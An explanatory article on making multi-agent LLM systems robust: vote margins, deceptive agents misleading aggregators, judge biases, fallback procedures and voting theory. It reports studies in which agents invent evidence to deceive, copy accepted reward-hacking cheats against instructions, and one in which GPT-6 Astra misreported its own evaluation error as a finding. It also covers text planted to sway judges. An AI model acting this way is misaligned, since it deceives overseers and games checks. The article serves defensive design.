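The other agents can't easily tell an honest mistake from a deliberate one. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines a faulty agent as one that follows the rules but answers wrongly, and an adversarial agent as one that breaks the rules. Only a faulty agent might correct itself after reading better answers.

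Software can easily detect a missing reply but not an incomplete one. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or damaged messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. Of the resulting failures, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong, but the share rose to 76.2% when part of a message's content was missing.

### How many changed ballots a vote can survive

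Suppose the leading answer has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$. If a faulty agent's ballot moves from the leader to the runner-up, the leader loses one vote and the runner-up gains one, so the margin shrinks by two. The leader is therefore certain to survive $f$ changed ballots only if

$$a - b > 2f.$$

If seven agents vote 5–2 and one of the five switches to the other answer, the leading answer still wins 4–3. If two switch, the other answer wins 4–3.

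The same test works on a finished count, without knowing which agents are faulty. If the recorded count is 5–2, one faulty agent can't have decided the result, but two could have. A missing ballot could have added at most one vote to the runner-up, so with $m$ ballots missing the condition becomes $a - b > 2f + m$. If only five of the seven agents reply and they split 4–1, the two missing ballots alone couldn't have changed the result, but they could have if one of the recorded votes was also faulty.

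*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) uses thresholds from older research on unreliable computers, which require $2f+1$ machines to tolerate $f$ crashes and $3f+1$ to tolerate $f$ malicious machines. The larger number applies when machines must reach agreement among themselves and a malicious one can send different messages to different peers. If a single trusted program collects one ballot from each agent, $2f+1$ agents are enough, because $f+1$ right ballots outvote $f$ wrong ones, even if the wrong ones are malicious. But this assumes that all the other agents are right, and language models are often wrong, so the margin of the vote is a better guide than the size of the panel.

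The margin also shows only that the faulty ballots didn't change the winner, not that the winner is correct. And $f$ counts ballots rather than incidents, so if three agents read the same false web page, that one source can change three ballots.

### When the faulty agent can persuade the others

The guarantee covers only ballots that the agents cast before any discussion. Once they read one another's answers, a faulty agent can change other agents' ballots as well as its own. Even without a faulty agent, debate tends to pull agents towards the majority.

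Lee and colleagues tested this with four GPT-5.6 Sol agents that solved every problem from HMMT 2025 when they worked alone. They then added three adversarial agents, which gave wrong answers and claimed to be completely confident. When the agents exchanged answers under a rule that relies on stated confidence, the accuracy of the four honest agents fell from 100% to 10%.

The researchers' own method kept accuracy at 93.3%. Each agent scores its peers' answers itself, discards a limited number of the lowest-scoring ones, and uses the rest to revise its own answer. With seven agents and six rounds, this takes 91 model calls. A plain vote on the first answers would have taken seven calls and scored 100%, because four agents were right and three were wrong. The method may be more useful when honest agents can learn from one another. The researchers tested only one kind of adversary.

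The confidence rule comes from *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that networks of seven language-model agents can work well with six malicious members. That conclusion is based on ten selected questions per task. In the first experiments, the "malicious" agents were mostly just weaker models. On GSM8K, the seven agents averaged 63% to 71% accuracy before discussion, whereas six agents that always answered wrongly would have kept the average below 15%.

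An honest agent with false information can mislead a group too, especially if it speaks last. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 0% to 17% of cases when it spoke first and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last. Having all the agents answer at the same time removes the advantage of speaking last.

### Deceptive agents in a mixture of models

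An aggregator reads every argument too, so a deceptive agent can influence the final answer directly. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a Mixture-of-Agents system with three models in each of two layers and Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator. They told some of the models just before the aggregator to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed them to invent evidence. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for the length of the answers:

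| Deceptive agents | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 48.29% |
| One | 43.75% |
| Two | 38.09% |
| Three | 24.68% |

The aggregator scores 38.1% when it answers alone, so two deceptive agents cancelled the whole benefit of the mixture. A single deceptive agent could do the same if it was strong enough. When Llama 3.1 405B was the deceptive agent in a similar mixture, the win rate fell from 49.2% to 37.9%.

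Whether a larger aggregator resisted better depended on the task. On multiple-choice questions about a long passage, larger aggregators did better, though most of the improvement came from moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters:

| Aggregator | No deceptive agent | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

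On AlpacaEval's open questions, one deceptive agent did about the same damage regardless of the aggregator's size. The multiple-choice test was also unusually hard for the aggregator because it couldn't read the passage and had to rely on the other agents' arguments. An aggregator that can check the source might resist deception better.

In the worst case Wolf and colleagues tested, each agent had a different part of the passage and Mixtral 8x22B was the aggregator. One deceptive agent cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing that agent and its part of the passage raised accuracy by 45 points, so losing that text lowered accuracy by only about three points from the original 92.8%.

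### A representative that decides after reading its peers

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a single agent that reads five peers' answers and reasons before giving the final answer. The researchers told some of the peers to argue for the same wrong option. The table shows the representative's accuracy on science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, and on questions from the BBQ bias test where the right answer is that the text doesn't say:

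| Adversarial peers out of five | GPT-4o, MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o, BBQ | o4-mini, BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 2 | 47.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 88.2% | 66.8% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 47.4% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 19.5% | 23.7% | 27.8% |

On BBQ, accuracy barely changed until the adversaries formed a majority. On MMLU-Pro, it fell with the first adversary, and two adversaries removed most of GPT-4o's gain over the 46.8% it scored without peers. Reasoning before answering didn't prevent the decline in OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini.

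The representative still did better than a vote when three of its five peers backed the same wrong answer. GPT-4o, as the representative, was right on 88.2% of the BBQ questions, while a plain vote among the peers would have been wrong almost every time.

Ko and colleagues varied the peers' apparent expertise by changing the model behind them, without giving any of them a title. A representative running Qwen2.5-7B scored 29.9% on MMLU-Pro against three adversaries running the same model, and 22.6% when the adversaries ran Qwen2.5-14B. GPT-4o adversaries lowered the score less, to 25.2%. The researchers suggest that a model is persuaded more by arguments from its own family.

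Longer arguments also misled the representative. When a lone adversary wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, accuracy on BBQ fell by 3 to 4 points with Qwen2.5-7B. With Qwen2.5-14B, it fell by about 10 points on questions where the text contained the answer, and hardly at all on the others.

The adversaries' style had a less consistent effect. Three adversaries that presented themselves as experts, used formal logic or appealed to emotion lowered the 14B model's accuracy by up to 7 points on ambiguous BBQ questions, but had no effect when the text gave the answer. With the 7B model, these styles did no extra harm and sometimes helped slightly. Except for o4-mini, the representatives were ordinary chat models from 2024 and early 2025, so 2026 models may respond differently to length and style.

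### Whether the team's structure contains the fault

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty agent into six existing systems running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchical teams, where a higher-level agent reviews the others' work. It fell by 10.5% in flat teams, where agents talk as equals, and by 23.7% in chains, where each agent passes its work to the next. Performance also fell more for writing code (22.6%) than for translation (4.7%). One of the two chains and one of the two flat teams could only write code, which may explain part of the difference between structures.

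Zhou and colleagues found a different ranking of team structures. When messages contained faults, flat teams still completed 53.0% of tasks, while chains and hierarchies completed about 3%. Nearly all of the flat teams' advantage came from faults in the last step, where an agent passes its evidence to the agent that checks or decides.

The two studies are consistent if recovery depends on whether the deciding agent has another source for the same information. The top agent in the hierarchical teams studied by Huang and colleagues saw several versions of the answer, so it could recover when one was bad. In the hierarchies studied by Zhou and colleagues, one damaged message could remove the only copy of the evidence. Switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of the failed runs, while switching to another model rescued at most 4.5%.

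### How a bad example spreads

A faulty agent can also lead its teammates to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. When agents running GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% broke this rule. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% broke it after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. A vote among agents that had seen an accepted cheat would probably return a cheat.

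Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. When a cheat had first been accepted, adding a note that an audit had reversed the decision lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%.

Warnings worked much better before the cheat was accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, and 82% cheated if the record labelled it as accepted. In another experiment without labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Models also differ greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

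### When nobody checks the whole result

Adding more agents doesn't ensure that one of them will catch a mistake. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers that divided the work. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs low, but they couldn't do both.

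The team's program caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, 3 points. A developer therefore can't predict the gap from the model's ability or from its results on another task.

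Agents in the teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but much less on the news task. Peer review and a group chat didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. The study covers only Claude models, and it treats the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one.

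### Defences and their costs

The defence that uses the least compute is to vote on the first-round answers, since this needs no extra model calls. It also preserves the margin guarantee, but agents can't correct one another before the vote. If a discussion follows, the software can flag any question where the discussion changed the winner.

A developer can also require a minimum number of replies and a minimum winning margin. With seven agents, requiring all seven replies and a lead of at least three votes means that one changed vote cannot change the winner. If the agents are independent and each is right 70% of the time on questions with two options, 68% of questions pass this test, and the winner is right on 96% of those. The remaining third need more answers, an outside check or a person. Waiting for every reply lets one slow agent delay the result, so the software needs a time limit,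 and it should treat an incomplete reply as missing and request it again.

Limiting the length of arguments should reduce the advantage of a long-winded agent, although Ko and colleagues didn't test a limit. The limit has to be long enough for a real calculation. The one in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments probably cut off many replies.

Software can also remove the answer that differs most from the others. Wolf and colleagues converted the answers into numerical representations of their meaning, sorted them into two groups and passed only the larger group to the aggregator. This raised accuracy from 44% to 82% in their worst multiple-choice case and fully restored the win rate on AlpacaEval. The method adds little computation, but it can discard a correct minority, and with only three answers it normally drops one even when every agent is honest. A version that needs more computation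 runs the aggregator on different subsets of the answers before grouping the results. It scored 80% on the same multiple-choice test.

An extra agent can also review and correct messages. In tests by Huang and colleagues, combining this reviewer with prompts that encouraged the agents to challenge one another recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. The reviewer adds model calls and can itself make mistakes.

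Checks with tools don't depend on how persuasive an agent is. But they must include tests the agents can't see, because in Vaid's experiments the cheats passed the visible ones. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, but didn't measure how well this works. Someone has to write and maintain those tests, and many questions can't be checked this way. It is safest to keep work out of the record that other agents read until the check is complete.

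## Guarding against failure of the judge

Removing a deceptive agent's answer doesn't help if the judge then picks a bad one from the rest. A judge or aggregator acts last, so its mistakes reach the user however good the agents' answers were.

The simplest guard is to call the judge or the aggregator only when the agents disagree, which also saves money. Suppose the agents are unanimous and right on 700 of 1,000 questions and split on the other 300, with at least one right answer in every split. A judge that fails 5% of the time gets 15 of the split questions wrong. It can't get the other 700 wrong, because all the answers it can choose from are the same. An aggregator that rewrites every answer and fails equally often gets 50 questions wrong. Adding agents doesn't lower either failure rate.

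### Position, length and style

A judge may prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. You can test for this by running each comparison twice with the answers in opposite orders and counting how often the judge's choice changes. With more than two answers, rotating the list puts each answer in every position.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran such comparisons with 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Each model judged pairs of answers, nearly equal in quality, that other models had given to everyday requests. The paper reports how often a judge picked one preselected answer in both orders. Doubling that rate gives the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent: about 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 21% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1% for Llama 3.2 3B. On the remaining pairs, the choice changed with the order or the judge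 gave no usable choice. Judges would probably be more consistent on an ordinary pool, where one answer is often clearly better.

Length also affects the choice. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, because they can cover more and completeness was one of the five judging criteria. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long answers kept high scores even when they were paired with unrelated questions.

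A cleaner test is to lengthen a wrong answer that the judge rejected, without adding facts, and see whether the judge now picks it. Confident style can be tested the same way, by rewriting an answer to make the same claims with more or less certainty. It's best to include questions that the judge can't answer from the text it's given. In tests by Ko and colleagues, an expert tone misled one model on ambiguous questions but had no effect when the text gave the answer.

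### Preferring its own answers

The judge often runs on the same model as one of the agents. Ansari and colleagues measured the resulting bias by comparing the places that different judges gave to the same answer. Call the place that a model gives its own answer $r_1$, with 1 as the best place, and the places that the other judges give the same answer $r_2, \ldots, r_J$, where $J$ is the number of judges. The model's bias on that answer is

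$$D = \frac{r_2 + \cdots + r_J}{J-1} - r_1.$$

This is the average place from the other judges minus the place from the model itself. All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality cancels out. The average places below follow from the win rates and overall ranks in the paper:

| Judge | Place the other seven gave its answers | Place it gave them itself | Bias, in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
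| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Claude Opus 5 could gain only one place, because the other judges already ranked its answers second on average, so its moderate figure may understate its bias.

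Hiding the authors' names doesn't remove the bias, which appeared even though all of these rankings were blind. When the researchers added the names on 200 of the questions, the average fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Dropping the scoring criteria made no clear difference either.

The bias extends to related models. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so Ansari and colleagues say it can't separate a judge's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's. But if all judges count equally, the figures of 1.22 and 1.27 together imply that a judge raised its own answers by about 1.4 places and its sibling's by about 1.2, compared with judges from other families. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, a 2026 study of models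 that judge images as well as text, also found a preference for the relative's output in nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models.

The doctors have not finished reviewing the rankings, so we don't yet know which judges were right. If the other seven judges undervalued an answer, the model that wrote it could have been right to rank it higher.

Some models are biased against their own answers. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models as judges and found that nine favoured other models' answers, eight favoured their own and three were close to neutral. They paired each judge's answer with an equally good one and showed the pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer both times in 19% of cases, whereas it chose a preselected answer both times in 42% of cases when other models had written the pair. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers, with corresponding figures of 74% and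 43%. More capable models weren't reliably fairer.

Subtracting the second rate doesn't remove general preferences for style or length, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The preselected answer is an arbitrary one of the two, so it is no more likely than the other to have the style the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still seem to favour itself. A neutral score can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B got one by almost never choosing the same answer twice.

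Part of a judge's apparent bias towards its own answers may be poor judgment. A model that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it can't recognise the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by using other models of similar ability as a baseline. The correction removed about 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, but on MMLU seven of the 11 models still had a significant preference for their own answers.

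Whatever the cause, the safest choice is a judge from a model family that supplied none of the answers. If that isn't possible, a developer can have several models rank the same blind answers and calculate $D$ for the intended judge. Changing the prompt can also help. Yang and colleagues had the more biased models pick the better of two answers on each of five criteria (relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity), then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

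### Blind spots and misleading text

A judge from another model family can still make the same mistakes as the agents. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D project by GPT-5.5 containing a fake that was visible only when someone opened the project and inspected its geometry. A judge that can't reliably operate the software won't make that inspection, so it has the same limitation as the agent it is checking. The paper also cites OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, a test of professional work. The grader agrees with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with one another.

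To check whether the judge shares the agents' blind spots, one can test how often it picks the correct answer on labelled questions that most of the agents get wrong, adding a correct answer wherever the candidates lack one. A judge that does well on ordinary disagreements but badly on these questions will approve the agents' most common mistakes. Giving the judge a tool or source that the agents lacked helps more than asking it to be careful.

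Text inside an answer can also mislead a judge, either through false reasoning or through remarks addressed to the judge instead of the user. Ji and colleagues attached the wrong reasoning to each answer and found that this made even recent models measurably worse at judging.

Developers can test whether irrelevant text sways the judge by adding praise or a harmless instruction to answers they know to be wrong and checking whether its choice changes. They can reduce the risk by marking the answers in the prompt as material to assess and by passing on only the parts the judge needs, such as the final answer and the calculation. Neither measure is guaranteed to work, so a judge that reads text from outsiders shouldn't be able to act on its verdict without a further check.

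### Missing and unreadable verdicts

A judge can also time out, run out of tokens or return a reply that the software can't read. The software may then wrongly treat the missing verdict as a real one, for example by defaulting to the first answer in the list.

A strong model can make this mistake too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment at the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low for the models it was evaluating, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

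Sending the judge several hundred realistic pools of answers, including the longest ones, gives an estimate of how often its replies are late or unreadable. Even if none of 300 calls fails, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. The software should record each missing verdict as missing, retry once, and, if the retry fails, use a rule that doesn't need the judge.

### Three judges instead of one

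A panel of judges removes the dependence on one model. Suppose each judge fails with probability $p = 0.05$, where failing means picking a wrong answer although a right one was available. If the failures are independent, a majority of three judges fails with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7%.

Now suppose that half of each judge's failures are common to all three. With probability $c = 0.025$, something in the question defeats every judge. Otherwise each judge fails separately with probability $q = 0.025/0.975$, or about 0.0256, which keeps its total failure rate at 5%. The majority now fails with probability

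$$c + (1-c)\left[3q^2(1-q) + q^3\right] = 0.0269,$$

or about 2.7%. More judges help very little after that:

| Judges | Majority fails, independent failures | Majority fails, half the failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 5.00% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 2.69% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 2.52% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 2.50% |

The second column of failures is more realistic. Its assumptions give a correlation of 0.49 between two judges' errors, not far above the 0.39 correlation among Kohli's nine models, which together had only about two effective votes.

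Adding two judges prevents 2.3 failures per 100 questions. If each judge call costs 2 cents, the two judges add $4 per 100 questions, so they save money if a wrong answer costs more than about $1.70. A developer can lower that threshold by calling the third judge only when the first two disagree, which gives the same majority verdict. In this example they disagree on about 5% of questions, so the average is 2.05 calls per question and the threshold falls to about 90 cents.

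A mixed panel works best against biases that differ between judges. If three judges come from different model families, only one can favour a given answer because a model from its own family wrote it, and the other two can outvote it. But if all three prefer long answers, the panel will too. A panel can also do worse than its best member, as Kohli's did on RewardBench.

### Judges that debate among themselves

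Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, compared a single judge with a vote of seven and with a debate among seven. All seven were runs of the same model. In the debate, each judge read the others' verdicts and reasons and judged again, for up to ten rounds or until all seven agreed. If they never agreed, the majority decided. These are the accuracies with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model in the study:

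| Test | One judge | Vote of seven | Debate among seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, better of two replies | 63.7% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| LLMBar, following instructions | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 69.5% | 72.0% | 74.3% |
| BIG-Bench, plausible sports statements | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| MLLM-Judge, tasks with images | 67.5% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| JudgeAnything, tasks with images | 81.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |

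Voting added 1.4 points on average, and debate added another 2.1. Most of these gains are smaller than the paper's margins of error, though debate's four-point lead over voting on LLMBar is probably real.

Weaker judges sometimes did worse after a debate. Llama 3.1 8B scored 78.7% on the sports statements as a single judge, 81.8% when seven judges voted and 74.0% after debate. Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats a vote if, among other conditions, at least one judge starts with the right understanding of the task and the judges' replies are independent once that understanding is fixed. The drop with Llama shows that real judges don't always behave as the proof assumes.

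The form of the debate also mattered. Hu and colleagues tried an existing system in which agents argue for opposing sides before a judge decides. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it scored below a single judge on four of five tests, including JudgeBench, where it scored 60.7%. They suggest that an equal hearing gives the wrong side an equal chance to persuade.

Debate also takes many model calls. Hu and colleagues stop it when the distribution of correct verdicts across a test set barely changes for two rounds in a row. On JudgeBench with Gemini, that happened after six rounds, so a question that stayed in dispute took about 40 calls, compared with seven for the vote and one for a single judge. Three rounds would have been nearly as accurate (67.6% against 67.7%). The stopping rule requires questions with known answers, so a developer would have to choose the number of rounds in advance.

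Larger panels did not clearly help either. With Gemma 3 4B, debates among 3 to 11 judges scored between 55.0% and 56.7% on JudgeBench, with no steady trend.

The judges soon agreed, as agents do in debates. After two rounds on JudgeBench, the seven judges were usually all correct or all wrong. A developer who uses a panel should therefore save the verdicts the judges gave before the debate. The study used copies of one model, so it doesn't show whether debate between different models would correct biases that only one of them has. For most systems, two separate judges, with a third to settle disagreements, are a cheaper first step than a debate.

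### Falling back on the agents' vote

A judge that changes its choice when the answers change places has given no useful verdict. The software can then ignore the judge and count the agents' votes, much as the system by Bilgin and colleagues does when its two rounds of scoring disagree. A complete procedure might be:

1. If all the agents agree, return their answer without calling the judge.
2. Otherwise, have the judge read the pool twice, with the answers in opposite orders.
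3. If it picks the same answer both times, return that answer.
4. If it changes its choice, times out or returns something unreadable, return the majority vote on the saved first-round answers. Record that the judge didn't decide.
5. If the vote is tied, get an outside check or pass the question to a person.

Let $g$ be the share of splits on which the judge is consistent, $a$ its accuracy on those, and $v$ the vote's accuracy on the rest. The accuracy of the whole procedure on splits without ties is

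$$g\,a + (1-g)\,v.$$

Suppose the judge is consistent on 80% of splits and right on 80% of those. On the other 20%, if there are two candidate answers, a single reading is right half the time, so a judge that reads each pool once scores 74%. If the vote is right on 75% of the inconsistent splits, falling back to it raises the score to 79%. Those splits are probably harder than average, and if the vote is right on only 60% of them, the score is 76%. The fallback requires a second reading of each split and helps only if the vote is right more often than the judge on the inconsistent splits.

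Falling back to a vote prevents one model from deciding every question. Anyone can recount the saved votes, and the margin again shows how many ballots could be faulty without changing the result. An agent whose text makes the judge's reply unreadable gains little, because it then has only its own ballot. But when the judge can't make a stable choice, a correct minority loses to the majority. A judge can also be consistently wrong, and swapping the order of the answers doesn't detect a preference for long answers or for answers from its own model family.

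An aggregator needs a fallback other than a majority vote, because free-text answers may have no majority. The software can return the unedited answer from the agent that does best on labelled questions, or show the user the separate answers. To detect instability, the developer can run the aggregator on the same answers in two orders and compare its conclusions rather than their wording, which will differ anyway.

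### The case for one accountable judge

A developer can also correct a single judge's errors in one place, which isn't possible with a vote. If three of five agents overlook the maintenance fee, the vote records only that A won. To prevent this, the developer has to change several agents, perhaps from different companies. If a judge misses the fee, the developer has its prompt, the pool of answers and a written verdict to work from. The developer can rerun the case, add an instruction to check recurring costs, and test the new version on past cases where the agents disagreed before using it.

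The evidence suggests such corrections can work. Training improved AgentAuditor's choices on MuSiQue and TriviaQA, and comparing answers one criterion at a time reduced self-preference without any training. In Srinivasan and colleagues' study of teams, the most reliable remedy also depended on one responsible agent.

A written verdict is only partial evidence, because the reasons a model gives may not be what determined its choice. Swapping or rewriting the answers is a stronger check, since it shows what changes the result. A provider may also update a hosted judge without notice, so the developer should log the exact model version and repeat the tests after every change. Because a model can't bear responsibility in the way a person can, a person has to be responsible for the judge's error rate and have the authority to switch the system back to the vote when that rate rises.

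Guarding against failure is harder with a panel, because each extra judge has its own prompt, version history and biases. One regularly tested judge with a working fallback may therefore be safer than three untested judges. A panel is worth adding when measurements on the real task show that its members fail on different questions.

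## Combining opinions and reasons when there is no answer key

A developer can measure a judge's error rate only on questions with known answers, and many group decisions have no known answer. Suppose a town can pay for a park, a library or a clinic, and three agents each represent a group of residents. The agents can look up what each project would cost, but not which one matters most. A vote may give a different result from a judge's decision, and nobody can test which is correct.

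### What to ask of a rule instead of accuracy

Fairness alone is enough to justify majority voting between two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes Kenneth May's 1952 proof that majority rule is the only rule that handles every possible set of votes, counts all voters equally, treats both options alike, and responds to changes, so that a single switched vote breaks a tie.

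Other rules fail at least one of these conditions. A consensus rule that requires two thirds of the agents to support a change favours the current policy. A judge that reads the agents' reasons may choose differently if two agents swap votes, because it finds one of them more convincing. That can be a good reason to use a judge on a factual question, but on a question of values it gives more influence to residents whose agents argue well.

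Even majority voting has problems when there are three or more options, and the developer has to decide which demands matter most. Residents may want a result that doesn't contradict itself, that nobody can manipulate by misreporting their views, that takes account of minorities, and that they would accept after reading it.

### When every option loses to another

Suppose the agents rank the three projects as follows:

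| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Park | Library | Clinic |
| Agent 2 | Library | Clinic | Park |
| Agent 3 | Clinic | Park | Library |

Two of the three agents prefer the park to the library, two prefer the library to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to the park. Whichever project the town picks, a majority would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described such cycles in the same 1785 work as his jury theorem. A simple vote and a ranked vote both tie, because each project is ranked first by one agent, second by another and third by the remaining one.

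Comparing the projects two at a time and dropping the loser produces a winner, but which one depends on the order. If the park is compared with the library first, the park wins and then loses to the clinic. If the library is compared with the clinic first, the library wins and then loses to the park. The project that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the result.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no other way of counting votes avoids the problem in general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent group ranking while also following unanimous preferences, ordering any two options only by how the voters rank those two, and giving no single voter control of the outcome.

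A judge therefore needs information that the rankings don't contain. It could ask how much each agent values each project, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | Park | Library | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The park has the highest total, but the library is best for whichever agent likes the result least. The judge's prompt should state which of these two ideas of fairness to use. The scores also help only if an 8 from one agent means the same as an 8 from another.

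An aggregator could instead propose something new, such as a library with a small garden. All three agents might prefer that, but none of them has ranked it, so the software should ask them about it before presenting it as the group's choice.

Cycles are fairly rare in small groups. Three agents can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these (5.6%) produce a cycle. If every ranking is equally likely, the share grows with the number of voters and options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that even small departures from that assumption can make cycles much less likely. Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line, like tax rates, and every voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite.

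### How the Schulze method breaks a cycle

With more voters, some majorities in a cycle are usually larger than others, and a rule can use the difference. Suppose nine agents rank the projects. Four rank them park, library, clinic; three rank them library, clinic, park; and two rank them clinic, park, library. The park beats the library 6–3, the library beats the clinic 7–2, and the clinic beats the park 5–4.

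Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, compares options through chains of such contests. A chain, or path, is only as strong as its weakest link. If $N(c_i, c_{i+1})$ is the number of voters who prefer option $c_i$ to the next option in the path, the strength of the strongest path from $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a,b) = \max_{\text{paths from } a \text{ to } b}\; \min_i\, N(c_i, c_{i+1}).$$

Option $a$ ranks above $b$ if $P(a,b) > P(b,a)$. For the nine agents, this gives:

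| Pair | Strongest path | Strongest path back | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park, library | Park → library: 6 | Library → clinic → park: 5 | Park |
| Park, clinic | Park → library → clinic: 6 | Clinic → park: 5 | Park |
| Library, clinic | Library → clinic: 7 | Clinic → park → library: 5 | Library |

The park wins, although five of the nine agents prefer the clinic. In effect, the method sets aside the narrowest majority in the cycle. In the three-agent example, every majority is 2–1, so all three projects tie and the town still needs a tie-break.

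An option that beats every other head to head is always the only Schulze winner, as *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) confirms. Schulze also proves that nobody can gain by entering several near-copies of an option. This matters when agents write the options themselves and many write much the same thing.

The method violates one of Arrow's conditions, because a losing option can affect the result. If the library drops out, the clinic beats the park 5–4 and wins. Voters can also gain by misreporting their views. The three agents who put the park last could move the clinic above the library. The clinic would then beat both rivals 5–4, and these agents would get their second choice instead of their last.

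Every reasonable ranking rule has this weakness. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that a voter can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that accepts all rankings, always names one winner and lets at least three options win, unless one voter decides everything. Human voters rarely know enough about the other ballots to take advantage of this, but agents that can read the other rankings could easily work out when lying would help. It is therefore safer to hide the ballots until everyone has voted.

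### When a vote on reasons contradicts a vote on conclusions

Groups often have to give reasons as well as a decision. Suppose the three agents agree that the town should build the clinic if the need is urgent and the running costs are acceptable, and not otherwise. They then give these judgments:

| | The need is urgent | The costs are acceptable | Build the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
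| Agent 2 | No | Yes | No |
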